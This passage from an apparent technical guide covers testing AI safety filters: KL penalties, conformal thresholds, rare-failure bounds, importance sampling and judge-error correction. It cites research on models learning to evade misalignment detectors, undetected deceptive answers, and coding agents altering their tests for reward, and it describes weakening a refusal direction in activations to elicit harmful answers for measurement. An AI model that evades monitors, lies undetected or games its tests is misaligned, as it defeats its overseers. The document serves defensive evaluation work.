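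OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for misalignment, beginning with probes of a model's internal activations. According to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards of flagged samples unchanged and keeps the samples in the training data, because penalising them could teach models to evade detection. Training may therefore continue to reward the flagged behaviour, so the developer has to correct it in some other way.

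### Penalising divergence from the base policy

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy. In the worked example, the best policy under a penalty of strength β is the base policy tilted by exp(reward/β), so training settles at one row of the first table instead of continuing down it. A modest change in β can make a large difference to safety, since the unsafe share of accepted answers stops at 0.55% with β = 1, 1.5% with β = 0.5, and 10% with β = 0.25.

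Cundy and Gleave found a similar effect when their detector caught about 70% of lies. With a strong KL penalty, the share of deceptive answers approached zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With the weakest penalties, the answers also became repetitive and followed a fixed template. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Every run with the strongest KL penalty in Hochberg's reanalysis had a gap of less than 10 points between the visible test and the full set of tests.

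A KL penalty can only preserve good behaviour that the base policy already has. Cundy and Gleave started from a model with honesty training, and they warn that results could differ for other models. Developers of reasoning models have been using weaker KL penalties, so a penalty strong enough to prevent evasion may be impractical for the largest models.

Under all three measures, the agent still gets rewarded for unsafe behaviour that goes undetected. Hochberg recommends removing this reward where possible. For example, if a coding agent can earn rewards by altering its tests, the builder can make the test files read-only and score the code on tests the agent never sees. Cheating then earns nothing, whether or not a monitor detects it. For tasks with no solution, the builder can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that it can't solve them. This reward has to be larger than the reward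 for concealed cheating, and the builder may need to check some of the reports so that the agent doesn't give up on tasks it could solve.

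## Testing whether the filter holds

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Further training can shift the miss rate, and a new reward model or more candidates can change what the filter returns. Builders therefore need a test they can repeat after every change.

### 1. State the limit

A limit of "0.5% unsafe" is ambiguous until the builder says what the percentage counts. An agent with an unsafe rate of 0.5% per action would take at least one unsafe action in 22% of 50-action tasks, assuming independent failures. An average over prompts can also stay under 0.5% even if 1% of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 40%.

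The harm rate also depends on the denominator. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a filter for agents that operate phone apps. It limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If the agent executes only half of the proposed actions, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of the executed actions to be harmful. The limit therefore does not guarantee, as the paper says it does, that at most 1% of executed actions are harmful.

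Even the type of average can change which system appears safer. On 150 harmful tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for an unfiltered agent called AutoGLM. But on a macro-average, which gives groups equal weight whatever their size, CORA's rate was lower, at 5.34% compared with 6.42%. The builder should choose the measure before seeing the results, and set separate limits for ordinary traffic, sensitive subjects and deliberate attacks.

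### 2. Set the threshold on fresh data

A classifier usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold chosen on those examples will let through more harm than expected. The builder needs a separate calibration set to choose the threshold and a third set for the final test. Feng and colleagues kept all the steps of a task in the same set, because nearly identical steps in two sets would make the test too easy.

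Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses a threshold with a guarantee that holds for a finite calibration set. Take a filter that checks one output per request and refuses if it rejects that output. People label n calibration outputs as safe or unsafe. For a threshold t, let Lᵢ(t) be 1 if output i is unsafe and has a penalty below t, and 0 otherwise. The builder picks the largest t for which

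[L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the next output is unsafe and accepted is then at most α. With α = 0.5% and 1,000 calibration outputs, the filter may accept at most four unsafe ones, because 5/1,001 is just under 0.5%. With fewer than 199 calibration outputs, the method has to reject every output.

If the builder already knew the next output's label and chose the threshold using all n + 1 outputs, the average loss over them would be at most α. If the next output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss would also be at most α. The builder doesn't know that label, so the formula adds 1, the worst-case loss. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never accepts more unsafe outputs, so the bound still holds.

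The phrase "equally likely to be any of the n + 1" expresses the assumption of exchangeability, which requires calibration and deployment data to be so alike that their order carries no information. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model must stay fixed and that exchangeability must hold given its training data. Reusing the classifier's training examples for calibration would violate the second condition.

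Deployment often violates it as well, because users change what they ask and attackers look for weak points. If calibration outputs are independent draws from one distribution and deployment outputs come from another, the expected loss can exceed α by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. A distance of 2% could turn a limit of 0.5% into 2.5%. When only the mix of prompts has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Feng and colleagues propose weighting by app, but nobody can calculate such weights for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

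The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. In the example with 1,000 outputs, about 44% of calibration sets would produce a threshold whose true risk is above 0.5%, assuming no ties between scores. To be 95% confident that a particular threshold keeps the risk within 0.5%, the builder should let it accept at most one unsafe calibration output instead of four.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds risk at a chosen confidence level, but it defines risk as the guard model's own estimate of how likely an output is to be unsafe. A harmful answer that the guard model rates as safe with high confidence adds almost nothing to this risk, so the bound does not limit true harm. Measuring true harm requires labels from a source other than the filter.

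Retrying creates another problem, because a stricter threshold can make unsafe answers more likely. Suppose a system has three candidates for a prompt: an unsafe one with a penalty of 0.1 and safe ones with penalties of 0.2 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all three, so a random choice is unsafe a third of the time. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises this to half the time, and a threshold of 0.15 leaves only the unsafe answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a stricter threshold can increase the loss, their basic method can fail almost completely.

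In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) solve this with two changes. They count each prompt's loss as the highest it reaches at the current threshold or any stricter one, and they add a refusal to the candidates with a fixed weight, 10% in their tests. With 20 candidates, the system refuses 10% of the time if all of them pass, 69% if one passes, and always if none do. In tests on factual errors in biographies and mathematics, the error rate stayed within every limit they set. The exact guarantee holds for a system that draws a fixed number of candidates, and it extends to unlimited resampling only as that number grows.

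### 3. Measure the whole system

Classifier accuracy alone doesn't determine how often unsafe answers get past the filter, so the final test has to use the same temperature, number of candidates, retries, ranking and fallback as the deployed system. Its results should list unsafe answers, safe answers and refusals separately, because a system can appear to improve just by refusing more.

One set of samples can be enough to test several values of N. Wachi and colleagues shuffled each prompt's 256 answers 100 times and each time treated the first N as the candidates. Shuffling reduces the noise caused by the order of the draws, but it adds no new prompts, so they calculated standard errors from the variation between prompts. This method works only if the candidates are independent. If a system uses scores to steer its search for the next candidate, the builder has to run the full search for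 each setting.

Testers can also run a version that picks at random among the accepted candidates. The share of its outputs that are unsafe measures how contaminated the accepted set is, and the difference between that share and the ranked version's measures how much ranking amplifies the contamination. In the ShieldGemma test with 256 candidates, when both safe and unsafe candidates passed the filter, an unsafe one had the highest score 35% of the time. A builder who sees a rate like this should replace or retrain the reward model before doing more work on the classifier.

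### 4. Bound rare failures

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A test with no failures in 3,000 outputs therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and each failure observed raises the limit.

| Failures in 3,000 outputs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Outputs needed for a limit of 0.1% with this many failures |
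|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

The earlier 500-step agent needed a failure rate of 0.002% per step, and confirming that rate would take about 150,000 steps without a failure. Small tests often can't show whether a prediction is right, either. Watts and Sokol measured a failure rate of 3.2%, but its 95% range of about 2.2% to 4.5% is too wide to choose firmly between their two predictions.

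The outputs also have to be independent. Drawing 100 answers to each of 30 prompts gives 3,000 outputs but only 30 prompts. If 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer, there is a 74% chance that the test includes none of them.

Drawing a single answer per prompt has the opposite weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%. The judge's mistakes may account for part of this increase. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests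 in a test of this size.

**Importance sampling** estimates such rare probabilities with fewer draws. The tester samples from a proposal q, a distribution that produces harmful answers more often than the base policy π, and then corrects for the difference. With k samples, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · π(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. It is correct on average because sampling from q and multiplying by π/q cancels q, which leaves the sum of π(y) over harmful answers.

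Suppose the base policy answers harmfully once in 10,000 draws and the proposal does so 20% of the time. In 500 draws, the base policy has a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers, while the proposal produces about 100. If every harmful answer had the same weight, that weight would be 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and the estimate would have a relative standard error of 9%. Sampling from the base policy would take over a million draws to reach the same precision. Real weights vary widely, so the reduction in draws is much smaller.

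Angell and colleagues built the proposal by first averaging a model's internal activations separately on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between these averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it from the activations makes the model more willing to answer. They could keep the proposal close to the original model by blending the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the best settings using a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

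They then asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to attack the models. Harm probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. In the table, the middle columns show one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and the last two cover a subset of 100 requests.

| Model | Harm probability, original wording | Harm probability, worst of 25 rewordings | Requests with a harmful answer in 100 draws, original | Requests with a harmful answer in 100 draws, worst rewording |
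|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.000093% | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000013% | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% | 17% | 64% |

These are the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording changes the probability less. Some rewordings also softened the request, such as one that asked about confronting a neighbour but left out the original's plan to beat him up. Still, ordinary sampling confirmed that many requests became much riskier, so a test with one wording per request can be badly misleading.

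Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If a share F of requests has a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that n new requests include at least one above τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. Their predictions were accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so many of the test requests were probably rewordings of the same originals as the requests used for prediction. Predicting the worst case for requests on entirely new subjects would be a harder test.

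Importance sampling can miss harms that its proposal rarely produces. Suppose the proposal makes one kind of harm common but produces another only once in 10,000 draws, as rarely as the base policy does. A run of 500 draws will probably miss the second kind, and the estimate will be too low with nothing in the results to show it. Estimates far below one in 10,000 are therefore hard to trust until a different proposal gives similar results. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

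This method needs a small change for a filtered system. If the system refuses after one rejection, h should be 1 only for answers that are both unsafe and accepted. If the system retries until an answer passes, the tester also divides the result by the acceptance probability. For best-of-N, the weight of a set of candidates is the product of N ratios. When N is large, this product varies too widely to be useful, so direct testing is usually the only option.

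### 5. Measure what the filter does to safe outputs

The builder should estimate the acceptance probability separately for each type of prompt and look at the lowest values as well as the average. Feng and colleagues found that CORA intervened unnecessarily at a rate of 19.23% on harmful tasks and 0.42% on benign ones. If harmful tasks made up 1% of traffic, the overall rate would be about 0.6%, and the builder would hardly notice the high rate on harmful tasks.

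Measuring false rejection rates requires safe outputs that people have labelled, grouped by subject and dialect. To compare dialects fairly, the test should express the same content in each one and use reviewers who know them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 1% versus 2% in false rejection rates, a test needs about 2,300 safe outputs per group. The test should also record how often users in each group end up with a refusal, because retrying can hide false rejections in one group but not in another.

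The odds between groups of safe outputs show whether the filter changes what users receive. In the first worked example, 1,000 safe answers would include about 918 ordinary and 82 sensitive ones from the base policy, and about 941 and 59 from the filtered system. The odds of an ordinary answer over a sensitive one are 1.4 times higher with the filter, but with two independent samples of this size, the 95% range for that factor is 1.0 to 2.0, which is barely enough to show a change.

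Running the classifier on a single sample of 1,000 safe base-policy answers is more precise. It measures the acceptance rates, 99% and 70%, directly and narrows the range for their ratio to about 1.2 to 1.6. This works for resampling with a fixed threshold. If the system also ranks the accepted answers, the builder still has to compare the outputs it returns.

Quality comparisons should use the same prompts before and after filtering. In Emmenegger and colleagues' tests, the filter mainly removed answers to prompts that the model found difficult, so the remaining answers came from an easier mix of prompts. Their average quality could rise even if no individual answer had improved.

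### 6. Check the judge

In the worked example, 0.21% of returned answers are unsafe. If the builder used the same classifier to judge them, the measured rate would be zero, because every returned answer has already passed it. People or a different model therefore have to label the answers, and their mistakes also affect the measured rate.

Let θ be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and g the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

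p = θs + (1 − θ)g.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

θ = (p − g) / (s − g).

Suppose the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones. With θ at 0.21%, it reports

p = 0.0021 × 0.9 + 0.9979 × 0.01 = 1.19%,

more than five times the true rate, because most of the answers it flags are safe. The correction recovers (0.0119 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.21%. On a prompt where 90% of answers are unsafe, the same judge reports 81%, which is too low. With these error rates, it exaggerates harm whenever the true rate is below 9.1% and understates it above that.

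The correction is much less reliable when the builder has to estimate the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags ten of 1,000 answers that people labeled safe. The estimate of g is then 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected unsafe rate is 0.8% at the bottom of that range and negative at the top, where the builder would report it as zero. This test therefore can't show whether the system meets a 0.5% limit on unsafe answers, however many answers the judge labels.

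*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge detected 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others (3.2%), so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. With only 94 pairs, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included the uncertainty in both error rates in their confidence intervals.

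*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − g is small, and that reusing it for another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. These rates may change after filtering, because the unsafe answers that pass a filter are often the hardest to recognise. If the judge detects 90% of unsafe answers in general but only 50% of those that passed the filter, the correction in the example gives 0.12% instead of 0.21%. The labelled examples should therefore come from the filtered system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide labels between estimating the two error rates. When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from g, so most labels should go to safe answers.

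Another option is for people to review every answer the judge flags. Out of 10,000 answers in the example, the judge would flag about 119, and reviewers would confirm 19 as unsafe. They would also need to check a random sample of the rest for harm that the judge missed. If they found no harm in a sample of 1,000, they could conclude only that such harm probably affects less than 0.3% of the unflagged answers.

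### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with N | The reward model gives high scores to unsafe answers that pass the filter | Choose at random among the accepted answers and see whether the rise disappears |
| Harm rises with the number of retries | Later tries come mostly from difficult prompts | Compare the unsafe share on each try, and test refusing after one rejection |
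| Acceptance collapses on some prompts | The base policy rarely answers them safely, or the classifier reacts to the subject or dialect | Have people label the rejected answers |
| Rejections fall during training | The policy has become safer, or it has moved towards harm that the classifier misses | Have people label accepted answers from the latest policy |
| The system meets the limit in testing but not in use | Calibration and deployment data are not exchangeable | Compare prompts and scores from both, then recalibrate on recent traffic |
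| The measured unsafe rate is close to the judge's false alarm rate | Most flagged answers are safe | Have people review the flagged answers |
| Rewording a request changes the result | The test covers too few wordings | Test several versions of each request, with many draws for each |
| A few samples dominate an importance sampling estimate | The proposal differs too much from the base policy | Try another proposal, and compare with direct sampling where harm is common enough |
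| One group of safe answers becomes much rarer | False rejections are uneven, or the ranking favours other groups | Compare acceptance rates by group, then repeat the comparison with the ranking turned off |
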